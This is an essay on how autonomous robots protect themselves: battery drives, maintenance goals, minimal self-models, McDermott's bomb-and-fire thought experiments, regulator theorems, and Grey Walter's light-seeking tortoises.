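# Self-preservation drives in autonomous robots: Shakey, the Mars rovers and the case for a minimal self-model

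## Reflexes, drives, goals and self-models: the basic ideas

A robot preserves itself when its hardware and software keep it in working order with no person there to do it. The subject is partly engineering, because a robot that wrecks itself is useless, and partly philosophy, because people describe similar behaviour in animals with words like hunger and fear.

A robot on Mars or the sea floor can fall over, overheat, drain its battery or break a joint, and nobody will come to help it, so its designers have to decide beforehand how it will handle such problems by itself. Fisher writes in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that a robot with no such provision suffers collisions and thermal and electrical damage, careless people break it, and it never goes for repairs. Designers can build in protection as a reflex, a drive or a standing goal, or they can leave it to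 follow from the robot's other goals.

### Four ways to deal with a falling battery

In *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) simulated a Mars rover on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with a charging depot in the middle. Each move uses one unit of charge, and a full battery holds 40. The farthest corner is 20 moves from the depot, so a full battery is just enough for the longest trip out and back.

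A protective reflex is a fixed response to a sensor signal that prevents or limits damage, with no prediction or planning. For example, the grid robot could have a cut-off that disconnects the motors when the battery voltage drops below a set value. This protects the battery from deep discharge but leaves the robot stranded, perhaps 15 moves from the depot.

Reflexes do better against dangers that call for the same fast response nearly every time. The robot arm in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) checks for hazardous contact a thousand times a second. When it detects one, it can freeze, pull back from the push, or only hold up its own weight so that it does not clamp a person. It starts to recover only after someone pushes it with a force of more than 10 newtons. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) describes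 an earlier, fictional version of the idea in the play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, where the robots feel almost no pain and so fail to protect themselves, and a character called Gall gives them pain as an automatic safeguard. The robot arm in that study has a pressure-sensitive skin, and its software computes a "pain" value from the pressure and uses it to control the withdrawal.

A drive is an internal signal that grows as some quantity the machine needs moves away from its safe range, and that changes which action the machine selects. Suppose the grid robot's drive to recharge is the missing share of its charge, (40 − c)/40, where c is the charge left. Each errand has a fixed pull between 0 and 1, and the robot acts on whichever is larger, the drive or the pull. On an errand with a pull of 0.5, it turns for the depot once its charge falls below 20. With a pull of 0.7, it carries on until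 the charge falls below 12. Unlike a fixed cut-off, a drive makes the turning point depend on what else the robot has to do. But this drive doesn't take distance into account, so a robot 15 moves from the depot on the second errand will turn back too late.

Working designs similarly use deviations from a desired level to guide behaviour. The robot Reachy, in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), has three needs called thirst, hunger and curiosity, each represented by a number from 0 to 1 with a set point of 0.5. The need farthest from its set point determines the action. The navigation system in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) combines battery level and elapsed mission time into one motivational signal, which suppresses wasteful behaviour more strongly as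 the deficit grows. Molina (2020), in *What is an intelligent system?*, separates the deviation (how far the charge is from where it should be) from the drive (how much weight the robot gives to that deviation). On this account, a cautious robot and an audacious one can act differently with the same charge.

Weighing a need against a task raises a problem of its own. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, writes the reward for a learning robot as

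r = r_task − λ · c_H

where c_H adds up the penalties for every internal variable outside its range and λ sets how much they count. He suggests that this may stop success at the task from making up for internal breakdown. A plain subtraction cannot guarantee that, since a large enough task reward outweighs any finite penalty. The same trouble arises between two needs. *The need of a self for self-driving cars* (2024) gives the case of a car so low on charge that it accepts a collision to reach the charger sooner, and concludes that the bodywork must always rank above the battery. That is a fixed order of priority, and no adjustment of weights quite replaces it.

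A standing goal, such as "avoid damage", is an aim that stays in force across tasks and can trigger planning when something threatens it. Computer scientists usually call it a maintenance goal, in contrast to an achievement goal, which a program drops once the goal is reached. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, use the example of a Mars rover that always keeps enough charge to return to base. In the definition Wu and colleagues use, a maintenance goal has four parts: a name, the condition to preserve, a set of plans that can restore the condition, and a time after which the goal lapses.

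The condition can be reactive or predictive. The reactive version sends the rover home when its charge falls to 20, which is enough to return from the farthest corner of the grid. The predictive version requires only that the charge exceed the number of moves back to the depot. If the rover is 5 moves from the depot with 20 units left and a target is 6 moves farther on, the reactive rule sends it home with 15 units unspent. The predictive rule lets it visit the target, where it has 14 units left for the 11 moves back, and it gets home with 3. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, every version reached all its targets, but the predictive rovers used less battery than reactive ones with the same kind of scheduler.

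A threshold triggers both reflexes and reactive standing goals, so the two may look alike, but a goal then requires a plan. *Anticipatory Thinking* (2019) describes a rover in which a low battery triggers the goal of a full one. A planner then works out how to drive to the power source and plug in. The cut-off has only one response, whereas the planner can find another route if a rock blocks the usual one.

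Derived self-preservation is staying in operation because that serves some other goal, without survival as a built-in aim. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin 2026) attributes it to goal-directed activity and explicitly not to a survival instinct. If the grid robot has only a list of errands and a planner that takes account of charge, the planner adds a stop at the depot whenever the robot would otherwise run out of charge before finishing. This protection lasts only as long as the errands do. Suppose the robot is 8 moves from the depot with 12 units left, and its last errand is 10 moves farther out. A robot with a predictive standing goal would recharge first, but one with only derived self-preservation drives straight there, finishes the job and runs out of charge, because no remaining errand requires it to return.

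| Protection | Senses | Stores | Predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective reflex | Battery voltage | One threshold, one response | Nothing |
| Drive | Charge | Safe range, a weight, the pull of other tasks | Nothing |
| Standing goal, reactive | Charge, position | Threshold with a margin, map | The route home, once the charge reaches the threshold |
| Standing goal, predictive | Charge, position | Condition, map, cost of a move | Charge along each possible trip |
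| Derived self-preservation | Charge, position | Errands, map, cost of a move | Whether a plan runs flat before the errands are done |

Most real robots mix these. *ReflexArc* (2026) describes a common arrangement, in which a dedicated pathway from the sensors acts before the slower planning layer can. The reflex often overrides the rest of the control system while it lasts. That does not work for a humanoid pulling its arm away from a contact, because the robot needs its balance controller during the movement.

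### Feedback, homeostasis and the limits of survival

Drives and standing goals both rely on negative feedback, in which the machine measures how far some quantity has strayed and acts to reduce the difference. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained the principle with a thermostat in *Design for a Brain* (1952). When a water bath cools, the thermostat increases the heating, and when the bath gets too warm, it reduces the heating. If the thermostat is set to 37°C and the bath is heated to 40°C, one can predict that the temperature will stay between, for instance, 36 and 40°C. If one component is fitted backwards, the feedback becomes positive, so every small deviation produces a larger one and nothing in the control circuit limits the temperature. A machine with no feedback cannot correct its errors either, and *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) points out that they accumulate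 unless the thing it controls is stable on its own.

Ashby's larger aim was to define survival without appeal to a life force. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect on him, but he soon dies if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Ashby called quantities like blood pressure essential variables. He proposed identifying them by experiment, disturbing each quantity to see whether the disturbance fades, or grows until the animal has turned into something very different. He defined an animal as surviving as long as its behaviour "takes no essential variable outside given limits".

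A survival variable is a quantity that must stay within limits for a machine to keep working. Gros (2009) uses the term for robots in *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems*, with battery status as the classic case. Homeostasis is corrective action that keeps such variables within their limits. Ashby's main illustration is blood sugar, which should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline and the liver turns its stores into glucose. Appetite also rises, so the animal eats. When blood sugar climbs too high, insulin and the kidneys bring it down.

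In that account, hunger is one of several corrective mechanisms, with the same status as the liver. Ashby also includes the reflexes that protect animals from collisions, since they keep the stress on skin and bone below breaking point. He extends the idea from simple actions, such as a thirsty fish swallowing, to long chains of action, such as a thirsty antelope searching, travelling and finding a way down to the river. Homeostasis is therefore the term for what reflexes, drives and plans achieve, and does not compete with them as an explanation. They can still fail, because a disturbance can always be too large for the mechanism.

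A thermostat regulates the temperature of a bath, but this is not self-preservation, because the thermostat keeps working even if the bath is at the wrong temperature. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) makes this distinction among artificial systems, many of which regulate variables but only some of which depend on that regulation to keep operating. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) adds that exposure to damage is not enough. Damage to a language model's weights can ruin it, but the weights do not count as essential variables because the model neither avoids nor repairs the damage. By these standards, Gros stretches his own term when he says that a chess program has one survival variable, its chance of winning, since a program that loses can start another game, while a rover with a dead battery may never move again.

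Survival variables can also conflict. Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, put a small robot in an arena whose charging station stood inside a high-temperature region (coloured lamps marked both), so it could not recharge without risking overheating. Their controller balanced the two needs. Another problem is that a machine with only homeostasis to maintain can simply stay put. The self-driving car proposal addresses this by lowering the battery level that the controller registers whenever the car has a destination, which prompts the car to set off.

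### Self-models by degrees

A self-model is information about the machine's own body, state or future actions that its control system uses to predict or choose. Candia-Rivera distinguishes internal variables that influence control from passive telemetry, which does not. A battery gauge that only feeds an operator's screen is telemetry. If a recharging rule uses the same gauge, the robot has a self-model, though about the simplest one possible.

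A single internal reading like this is the lowest degree of self-model. A record of where the robot is, which way it faces and how its joints are positioned holds more, but it describes only the present. Molina notes that engineers use "world model" both for a memory of how things are and for a device that predicts what an action would change. The term "self-model" is ambiguous in the same way. A model of how the body responds to commands is predictive, since it can estimate how far a given current to the wheels will move the robot and how much charge that will use. By running such a model over a whole plan, the robot can predict its own future, including one in which it is in a crater with an empty battery. The predictive grid rover does a simple version of this with a self-model that contains only one rule, that each move uses one unit of charge.

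A robot can sometimes protect itself well without the higher degrees. The humanoid in *First do not fall* (2022) avoids falling after damage by leaning on a nearby wall. When the robot detects a loss of power, a trained neural network uses the robot's posture and the wall's distance and angle to choose where to place the hand. The method prevents more than 75 per cent of the avoidable falls, and it worked in three of four situations on the real robot. It does not need a correct model of the damaged body. Whether this is a pure reflex is debatable, because the network had already learned in training which contact positions work. At the moment of falling, though, the robot needs little information about itself beyond its posture.

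The minimal self-model for a protective behaviour is the least such information the behaviour needs. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) offers a fairly exact way to define "least". A model of a machine can treat some of its states as the same. At one extreme it distinguishes every state, and at the other it merges them all, so that an observer can say only that "it persists". The reactive rover's rule merges 41 possible charge levels into two, above 20 and not above 20, and ignores position. The predictive rule has to take position into account as well. But such models cannot all be ranked from least to most detailed, because one robot may track its posture finely and have no reading of its battery while another does the reverse, and neither model contains the other.

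Ashby and Roger Conant later set out to prove a stronger claim, that a regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. They had in mind the brain as the regulator of its owner's survival. How much this settles for robots depends on how broadly "model" is defined, since even a threshold on a charge reading might count as one.

None of these degrees implies awareness. Each consists of stored numbers and calculations that work the same way in the control system whether or not the machine feels anything. A prediction of the machine's own future is a longer calculation about the object running the program. Candia-Rivera states that his framework does not imply subjective experience. Fisher gives the example of his vacuum cleaner, which returns to its charger without any sign of panic. He allows that a machine able to reason about time could work out that it will one day cease to exist, but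 argues that it would also need feelings to fear this, which is a further assumption. These points do not rule out machine awareness, but a self-model alone is not enough evidence for it.

### Drive, self-model and emotion as separate questions

People who talk about a robot's "survival instinct" conflate three questions: whether staying intact requires a drive, whether it requires a self-model and of what degree, and whether the resulting state is an emotion. These questions arise for every such robot, from Shakey, the mobile robot that researchers in California built in the late 1960s, to the Mars rovers.

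The answers to these questions can differ for the same machine. A voltage cut-off protects a battery with no drive and hardly any self-model. Reachy's hunger is a drive based on a single number. The predictive rover tracks its position and forecasts its charge, but it only checks whether a condition holds and has no signal that grows more urgent. We can therefore test for a drive by checking whether a graded signal inside the machine changes what it does, and for a self-model by checking which information could be removed before the protection failed. Emotion is harder to test for. Gros, for example, treats emotions as a layer of motivation separate from the survival instinct, so a machine could keep every survival variable in range and still have no emotions.

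## The robot beside the bomb: the argument that an acting machine must represent itself

The predictive grid rover gets home safely using only its position, its charge and the energy each move uses. In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a chapter of his book *Mind and Mechanism* (2001), the American computer scientist Drew McDermott argues that a robot that predicts events around it and acts on those predictions also needs a symbol for itself, which it must treat differently from all its other symbols. McDermott uses this argument to introduce a theory of consciousness and draws a definition of free will from it, but one can assess the argument without accepting either.

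### Why the robot's own choice stays open

McDermott's robot has a causal model like those engineers use in simulations, except that it models the robot's current situation. The robot uses one symbol in the model, R, to denote itself. When it detects an object, it records that R knows the object is there. When it has a list of orders ready for its motors, it assumes in its simulation that R will carry them out.

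The robot is standing next to B, a bomb with a lit fuse, and its model includes both facts. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The fuse is burning, so B will explode.
2. R is next to B, and nothing on the robot's current list of actions moves R.
3. The explosion will therefore destroy R.
4. The robot has a standing order to avoid damage, so it discards the list and searches for actions that would protect it.
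5. It finds that leaving the room would work, and rolls away.

The prediction in step 3 never comes true, because it depended on the robot's projection of its own behaviour, and making the prediction changed that behaviour. An outside observer could describe the episode as ordinary cause and effect, from perception to prediction to a new list of actions. McDermott argues that the robot's model can't represent this chain accurately, because running the model is one of the links. If the robot tries to find out what R will do by simulating R on a faster processor, the simulated R will at some point look for a faster processor too. If it reads through R's program instead, it eventually reaches the instruction to read through R's program. It can conclude only that the bomb will destroy R if R stays and won't if R rolls away, and that conclusion causes the robot to roll away.

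The designer therefore has to exempt R's choice of action from the model's causal laws, but R's body is still an ordinary object. Suppose the fuse has 20 seconds left, R will be safe 15 metres away, and its top speed is 1 metre per second. The model should treat the speed, the distance and the force of the blast as it would for a cart parked in the same place. It leaves open only when R sets off, and it can calculate that R has to start within 5 seconds. The action is an input to the model, and the planner tries different values for it.

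McDermott says that the "must" here is only a requirement of rational design. A modelling system that treated its owner's next move as just another event to predict would be useless for controlling behaviour. He suggests that evolution may have achieved the same result in animals by simpler means, with a blind spot that keeps them from ever asking what causes their own choices.

### Getting out of a burning building

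A simple reflex could also save a robot from a bomb, so McDermott's second example is a fire. A reflex can jerk an arm back from a hot surface, but getting out of a burning building takes a long string of actions in the right order. The robot has to detect the heat, predict that it will get worse, and set up a goal, G1, "that R be out of the building". It may have a second goal, G2, "that R know whether any human is in the building".

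Whether saving itself (G1) or the search (G2) takes priority depends on the circumstances. If the owners ordered the search when they had no reason to think anyone was inside, they would probably prefer the robot to save itself. If fewer people have come out than went in, the search comes first. The robot also has to keep reassessing this priority, because the fire becomes more likely to destroy it as the heat rises. In McDermott's example, the temperature readings go off the scale and the robot finds no sign of the baby it came for. G1 becomes more urgent and G2 less likely to succeed, until the robot gives up the search and flees.

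G1 is a standing goal, but its rising urgency also makes it work like a drive. The planner finds the way out, and the drive determines when the robot takes it. McDermott gives no formula for weighing a possible rescue against the risk to the robot. Under a simple one, the robot would search for another minute as long as the chance of saving someone in that minute, multiplied by the value of a life, exceeded the chance of losing the robot, multiplied by the value of the robot. If the owners value a life at a thousand robots, and the robot has a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed in the next minute, it should still stay if the chance of a rescue is better than 1 in 2,000. Whether a chance is "negligible" therefore depends heavily on the relative value of a life and a robot, which the owners have to supply.

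McDermott expects readers to ask why such a robot needs a "desire" to survive when its builders could just program it to leave. He replies that a robot which models its choice as open has to find a reason in its model to favour one action over another. He imagines the rescue robot, M, meeting another robot, C, which controls the house and has orders to burn itself up because the house is condemned. When C asks why M is taking corridor A, M can answer that there is less fire there. But when C asks why M objects to its own destruction, M has no answer. "Because I was designed that way" would state a cause, when C asked for a reason, and M might not even know it. M takes it as self-evident that its destruction would be bad. McDermott argues that reasons have to stop somewhere, because a creature that could question the value of everything would never act.

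McDermott considers a robot whose final aim is its owners' happiness and which preserves itself only to serve that aim. He doubts that this would work, because the robot usually can't judge everything that affects its owners' happiness, or how its own loss would affect them. He thinks it more practical to build in a desire for survival that a direct order can override. His argument depends on the robot's limited information, so it gets weaker as robots get better at judging consequences.

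McDermott also concedes that not every intelligent creature needs an overriding wish to survive, and that it should be possible to build a robot without one. C already comes close, since it can hold a conversation while carrying out its own destruction. So a robot that plans needs some final preference, but its builders choose whether to give it a preference for survival. "Desire" in this sense also means fairly little, since the grid rover's rule about its charge is equally final. The rover stores no reason for that rule. McDermott also suggests that the robot would feel something like unpleasantness from the heat, but the argument about desire doesn't depend on that.

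### Which robots need a symbol for themselves

McDermott draws his conclusion about systems that model their own behaviour, use the model to select actions and have beliefs about their own decisions, so he assumes a self-model from the start. He shows how such a robot has to treat its self-symbol, but not that a machine needs one to escape a bomb. A robot with a fuse detector wired to its wheels would escape without a model. Even in the fire, a robot that always moved towards cooler air would get out of some buildings, although it would get stuck in any cool room with no exit. Planning helps most in situations that the builders did not foresee in detail.

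Some planners can do without a symbol like R as well. The grid rover plans with its position and charge, but its program doesn't label these as the rover's own, because its model contains no other rovers. Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *The roots of self-awareness*, explain when a label becomes necessary. They start with a story from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that the bag was in his own cart. In their version, a robot called JP-B4 sees oil on the floor and stores the belief that some robot is leaking. JP-B4 needs separate symbols for itself and another robot, KQ-C5, if it should drive to the repair shop when it is leaking but tow KQ-C5 there when KQ-C5 is leaking.

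The word "I" doesn't solve the problem. Suppose JP-B4's repair routine is to find the leaking robot, grab it and tow it to the shop. Given the belief "I am leaking oil", it will search for a robot named "I" and report that it can't find one. The programmer can fix this by adding an exception that makes the robot just drive to the shop if the name is "JP-B4". The robot could then use "I" correctly in English, while only the symbol "JP-B4" affected where it went. Anderson and Perlis define a self-representation by three conditions: the robot uses the symbol, the symbol stands for that robot, and any action the robot directs at the symbol's bearer is directed at itself.

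McDermott's R meets these conditions because the command "R rolls away" turns this robot's wheels. This link to the wheels matters more than the exemption from causal laws. A robot with the exemption but without the link would correctly conclude that R ought to leave, but it would wait for R to leave instead of moving its own wheels.

The robot beside the bomb therefore needs a fairly small self-model: where R is, how fast it can move, which actions are pending, and the connection from R to the motors. It doesn't need to know its own shape or how its circuits work. Anderson and Perlis suggest a satellite positioning receiver that files every reading under the robot's own symbol, so the robot doesn't have to work out which of the objects around it is R.

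The labels become more important when robots share information. Anderson and Perlis imagine a rescue team in which every robot has access to the others' perceptions and beliefs. One robot must run from an oncoming train, while another must keep still because a tiger is prowling nearby. If the robots pool these beliefs without recording whose they are, the first may keep still and be hit by the train, and the second may run and be caught by the tiger.

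### Can a program contain a complete model of itself?

McDermott says that the robot's model would have to include a complete model of itself to capture the whole causal chain, and he calls this "incoherent". For the robot's program, that is too strong. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can refer to their own full text. Take any computable procedure g that accepts a program's text and some further input y. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program e which, given y, produces exactly what g produces from e's own text and y:

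e(y) = g(text of e, y)

A programmer can therefore give a robot access to its complete listing. The line "inspect R's listing" does no harm there, because it is only a few characters of text that the robot can read without executing.

The difficulty begins when the robot runs the listing to find out what it is going to decide. Suppose the decision takes T steps, including a full step-by-step simulation of the same decision and at least one more step to act on the result. The simulation takes at least as many steps as the process it simulates, so T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for any finite number. A faster processor doesn't help, because the simulated decision uses that processor too.

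A shortcut that predicted the choice without simulating every step would avoid this argument, but a second would still apply. Read literally, McDermott's rule keeps the robot on its current list, which contains no movement, unless its model predicts damage. If the model predicts that R will stay, it also predicts damage, so the robot leaves and the prediction is false. If the model predicts that R will leave, it predicts no damage, so nothing triggers a new plan and the robot stays beside the bomb, which makes this prediction false too. An engineer could predict the robot's behaviour correctly, because her prediction plays no part in the decision.

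To choose between staying and leaving, the robot has to compare what would happen if it stayed with what would happen if it left. A robot built to do whatever its model predicts would always predict itself correctly, but its predictions would not help it choose, because "R stays and the bomb destroys it" would also come true if the model predicted it.

The obstacle is therefore narrower than McDermott makes it out to be. A robot can store its full program and predict a good deal about its own thinking. If planning usually takes it 2 seconds and it must set off within 5 seconds, it can calculate that it has time to plan. A complete record of its present state is harder, because a memory can't in general hold an exact copy of its entire contents and anything else. But the robot can get away from the bomb without such a record, as long as it doesn't treat its choice as settled while it is still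 making it.

### The theorem that every good regulator is a model

McDermott's argument covers robots that plan with a causal model. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) attempts a much more general proof, covering anything that successfully regulates anything else.

In their setup, a system produces an event s, the regulator makes a response r, and the two together determine an outcome z. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, s is the bird's flight, r is the hunter's aim, and z is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby measure success by how little the outcomes vary, using the entropy

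H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero when the outcome is always the same. The best regulator is the one with the lowest entropy.

The proof begins by supposing that the best regulator responds to the same event s sometimes with r1, which leads to outcome z1, and sometimes with r2, which leads to a different outcome z2. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not the best. All of an optimal regulator's responses to the same event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and one can keep one response per event and drop the rest without loss. The result is a function from events to responses, r = h(s). Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system and conclude that making a model is compulsory.

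They prove that at least one of the best regulators responds to each event in a fixed way. They acknowledge that other optimal regulators may not be models, and call these "unnecessarily complex". The proof also relies on premises that are highly unlikely to hold in real settings, according to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025).

Critics object most to the weak sense of "model". Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, describes a golf green that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator on this green. Its angle is a function of the hole's position, because a constant is a function of anything, so the putter is a model of the hole's position by Conant and Ashby's definition. John Wentworth makes a similar complaint in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021),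 where he points out that a regulator that copied its input to its output would also qualify as a model. He adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system.

The bomb example shows both weaknesses. A fuse detector could make the robot roll away when the fuse is lit and stay when it isn't. Its response is a fixed function of the bomb's state, so it counts as a model of the bomb, although it is a reflex and predicts nothing. The entropy measure is no better as a definition of survival, because a robot that the bomb destroys every time has an entropy of zero, the same as one that always escapes.

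Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper does draw a distinction that is useful for self-preservation. In what they call error-controlled regulation, a cow's brain increases heat production after the blood has cooled. In the other kind, the cow's skin senses a stream of ice-cold air, and its blood temperature rises without falling first. They regard error control as inferior because it always lets some of the disturbance through. A robot beside a bomb can't use error control at all, because the explosion would destroy it before it could make a correction. It has to respond to the cause of the error, which it can do through either a prediction or a well-chosen reflex.

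Some of the critics also worked out what would make the theorem's conclusion true in a more interesting sense. Wentworth adds the conditions that information arrives in two rounds, that the regulator has to store something in between but should store as little as possible, and that the second round determines which of many different problems it has to solve. Suppose a robot studies a building on its way in and learns only later whether its orders are to search, to flee or to put out the fire. If the possible orders are varied enough, the least it can store and still act optimally is a full set of probabilities for the states the building might be in, which is a model in the ordinary sense. Thobani requires a model to make predictions that represent variables in the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour, a standard that McDermott's robot meets and the putter doesn't.

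*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the theorem with one that holds for every good regulator. Virgo and colleagues consider pairs (x, y), where x is the state of the agent and y the state of its environment, and mark some as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good pairs that the combined system never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states y paired with x in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change with each sensor reading in a logically consistent way.

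The drawback is that the model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. The theorem also covers agents that regulate their own internal state, such as an animal keeping its body temperature steady, but the model is still of the environment. The environment can include the agent's position, but the theorem doesn't provide a model of the agent's own workings. So even this more general result doesn't show that a self-preserving machine must have a self-model.

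### What general agents must know

A more demanding result comes from four researchers at Google DeepMind. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to n steps to complete in order. On every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. They prove that anyone who can query the agent about what it would do can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

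√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a choice of goals and see which it picks. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70 per cent of the time, and the robot can choose between having the door open on at most r of 10 pushes and having it open on more than r. Each goal requires a different first move, so the first move reveals the choice. The better bet is "more than 6" when r is 6 and "at most 7" when r is 7. The robot's switch at 7 indicates that it gives each push a probability of roughly 0.7 of opening the door, which an observer can learn without looking inside its program.

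Even a mediocre agent needs an accurate model if its goals are long. With δ = 0.5 and goals of 101 steps, the model's error in estimating a 50% probability is at most 0.1. With 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.01. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. They tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

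Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that can't observe everything and to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5. He also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required. An agent that randomises must still learn about its environment, though its behaviour reveals a less precise model than a deterministic agent's does.

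Whether this extends to self-models depends on what counts as the environment. If the states include the robot's charge, position and temperature, the recovered probabilities cover those too, and the agent's choices contain information about its body. The choices needn't contain a prediction of what the agent will decide, because the recovered model takes the action as an input, and McDermott's robot treats R the same way. Richens and colleagues also state that they prove only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

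The proof has two further gaps when applied to self-preservation. It assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state. Destruction breaks this assumption, because no sequence of actions leads back from it, and Cifuentes keeps the assumption in his version. The error bound is also loose for rare events. If a step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tipping the robot into a hole, the bound with δ = 0.5 and 101-step goals allows an error of about 0.006, so an agent that treated the fall as impossible would be well within it. The theorem therefore does little to show that an agent must represent rare, irreversible accidents, the kind a robot beyond rescue most needs to predict.

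### Using the world as the model, and knowing what one does not know

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation". As Richens and colleagues summarise it, he held that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without explicit representations. His group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built robots from layers of simple behaviours that ran at the same time. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Another robot collected drinks cans from offices. Its arm started reaching when it sensed that the wheels had stopped, without waiting for a message that the robot was in position.

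By the broad definition, the arm's use of the wheel reading is a small self-model. Brooks rejected stored descriptions, and for many dangers he had a good case. A robot that can sense a wall in time doesn't need a map with the wall on it. The bomb is a harder case for him, because the robot can't sense the explosion until it is too late. A robot of his kind could still have a layer that flees from burning fuses, but its designer would have made the prediction in advance, and the robot would be protected only against dangers the designer thought of.

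The DeepMind theorem counts against Brooks's claim that all intelligent behaviour can arise without a model. It is consistent with his robots working without one, because they had a few fixed behaviours and did not need to pursue arbitrary long goals. Richens and colleagues grant that agents trained without explicit models now generalise across a wide range of tasks, as Brooks would have expected, but they point to growing evidence that such agents learn models implicitly.

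John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought a robot would need far more self-knowledge than McDermott's R. *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995) defines a program as conscious of itself if it has certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. McCarthy said a robot would need "quite a lot" of this consciousness for the ordinary tasks people will give it. His requirements include observing its own body and the state of its power supply, although he did not think robots needed humanlike emotions. No program of the time had this kind of consciousness, so he offered only fragments of a logical language for a robot to describe its own state of mind.

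McCarthy's main example is a robot that has to conclude that it can't settle a question from memory and must look for the answer outside. This is hard because failing to find an answer so far doesn't prove that more thinking won't produce one. McCarthy borrows a method from the logician Kurt Gödel to prove that the robot doesn't know something. If the robot's beliefs are consistent, and adding either "the door is locked" or "the door is not locked" to them creates no contradiction, then the robot doesn't know whether the door is locked.

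McDermott's fire robot needs some knowledge of this kind, since G2 is a goal about what R knows. To search, it would probably need only a list of the rooms it has not yet entered, which is much less than McCarthy's logical language. But if it has to decide whether corridor B is passable and its memory doesn't contain the answer, it needs to recognise this quickly. Otherwise it will keep running simulations in the fire when it should go and look.

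## Grey Walter's tortoises: recharging without a self-model

About four decades before Brooks argued for robots without stored descriptions, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two such robots at his house in Bristol. He called them tortoises, named them Elmer and Elsie, and was showing them to the press by the end of 1949. He designed them to return to a lit hutch and recharge when their batteries ran low, although they had no map or battery gauge.

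Walter studied brain waves at the Burden Neurological Institute, and he suspected that a brain's abilities depend more on how richly its cells are connected than on how many it has. He couldn't build 10 billion cells, so he built machines with two. By his count, two cells, A and B, can behave in seven ways: neither is active, only A is, only B is, both are but independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. He published little on how the machines worked. Most of the detail comes from papers in the institute's archive, which Owen Holland printed and checked against photographs in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003).

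### Two valves, two relays and a lamp

Each tortoise had three wheels. One motor drove the front wheel and a second turned its steering column, always in the same direction. A photocell on top of the column faced the same way as the front wheel. The shell hung from a rubber mount, and displacing it closed a switch.

Between the sensors and the motors were two valves (vacuum tubes that amplify a signal), each controlling a relay. A relay that was on sent current to the driving motor, and a relay that was off sent it to the steering motor. The first relay's current had to pass through a small headlamp and a resistor, which roughly halved it. The circuit described by Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, has three states, depending on the light:

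| Light on the photocell | First relay | Second relay | Driving motor | Steering motor | Headlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed | Lit |
| Moderate | On | On | Full speed | Stopped | Out |
| Bright | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed | Lit |

In the dark, the first valve conducts fully and holds its relay on. It also keeps the voltage on the second valve low, so the second relay stays off. The tortoise creeps forward while its front wheel swivels round and round, so it travels in loops and its photocell sweeps the room.

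Moderate light slightly reduces the current through the first valve. The first relay stays on, but the second valve amplifies the change and switches on the second relay. The steering stops and the tortoise runs forward at full speed. It seldom runs straight at the lamp, because the wheel stops at whatever angle it had when the light reached the photocell. It drifts off course until it loses the light, then scans again, sometimes through almost a full turn. Each correction leaves it pointing closer to the lamp. Scanning also keeps the tortoise from getting stuck halfway between two equal lamps, because the photocell reaches one before the other. Walter offered this as a mechanical version of free will.

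The light reaching the tortoise gets stronger as it approaches the lamp. If the light is just strong enough to switch the second relay at four feet, it is four times as strong at two feet. Eventually it also releases the first relay, and the steering motor starts again at half speed. The tortoise then swerves away from the lamp, still at full driving speed.

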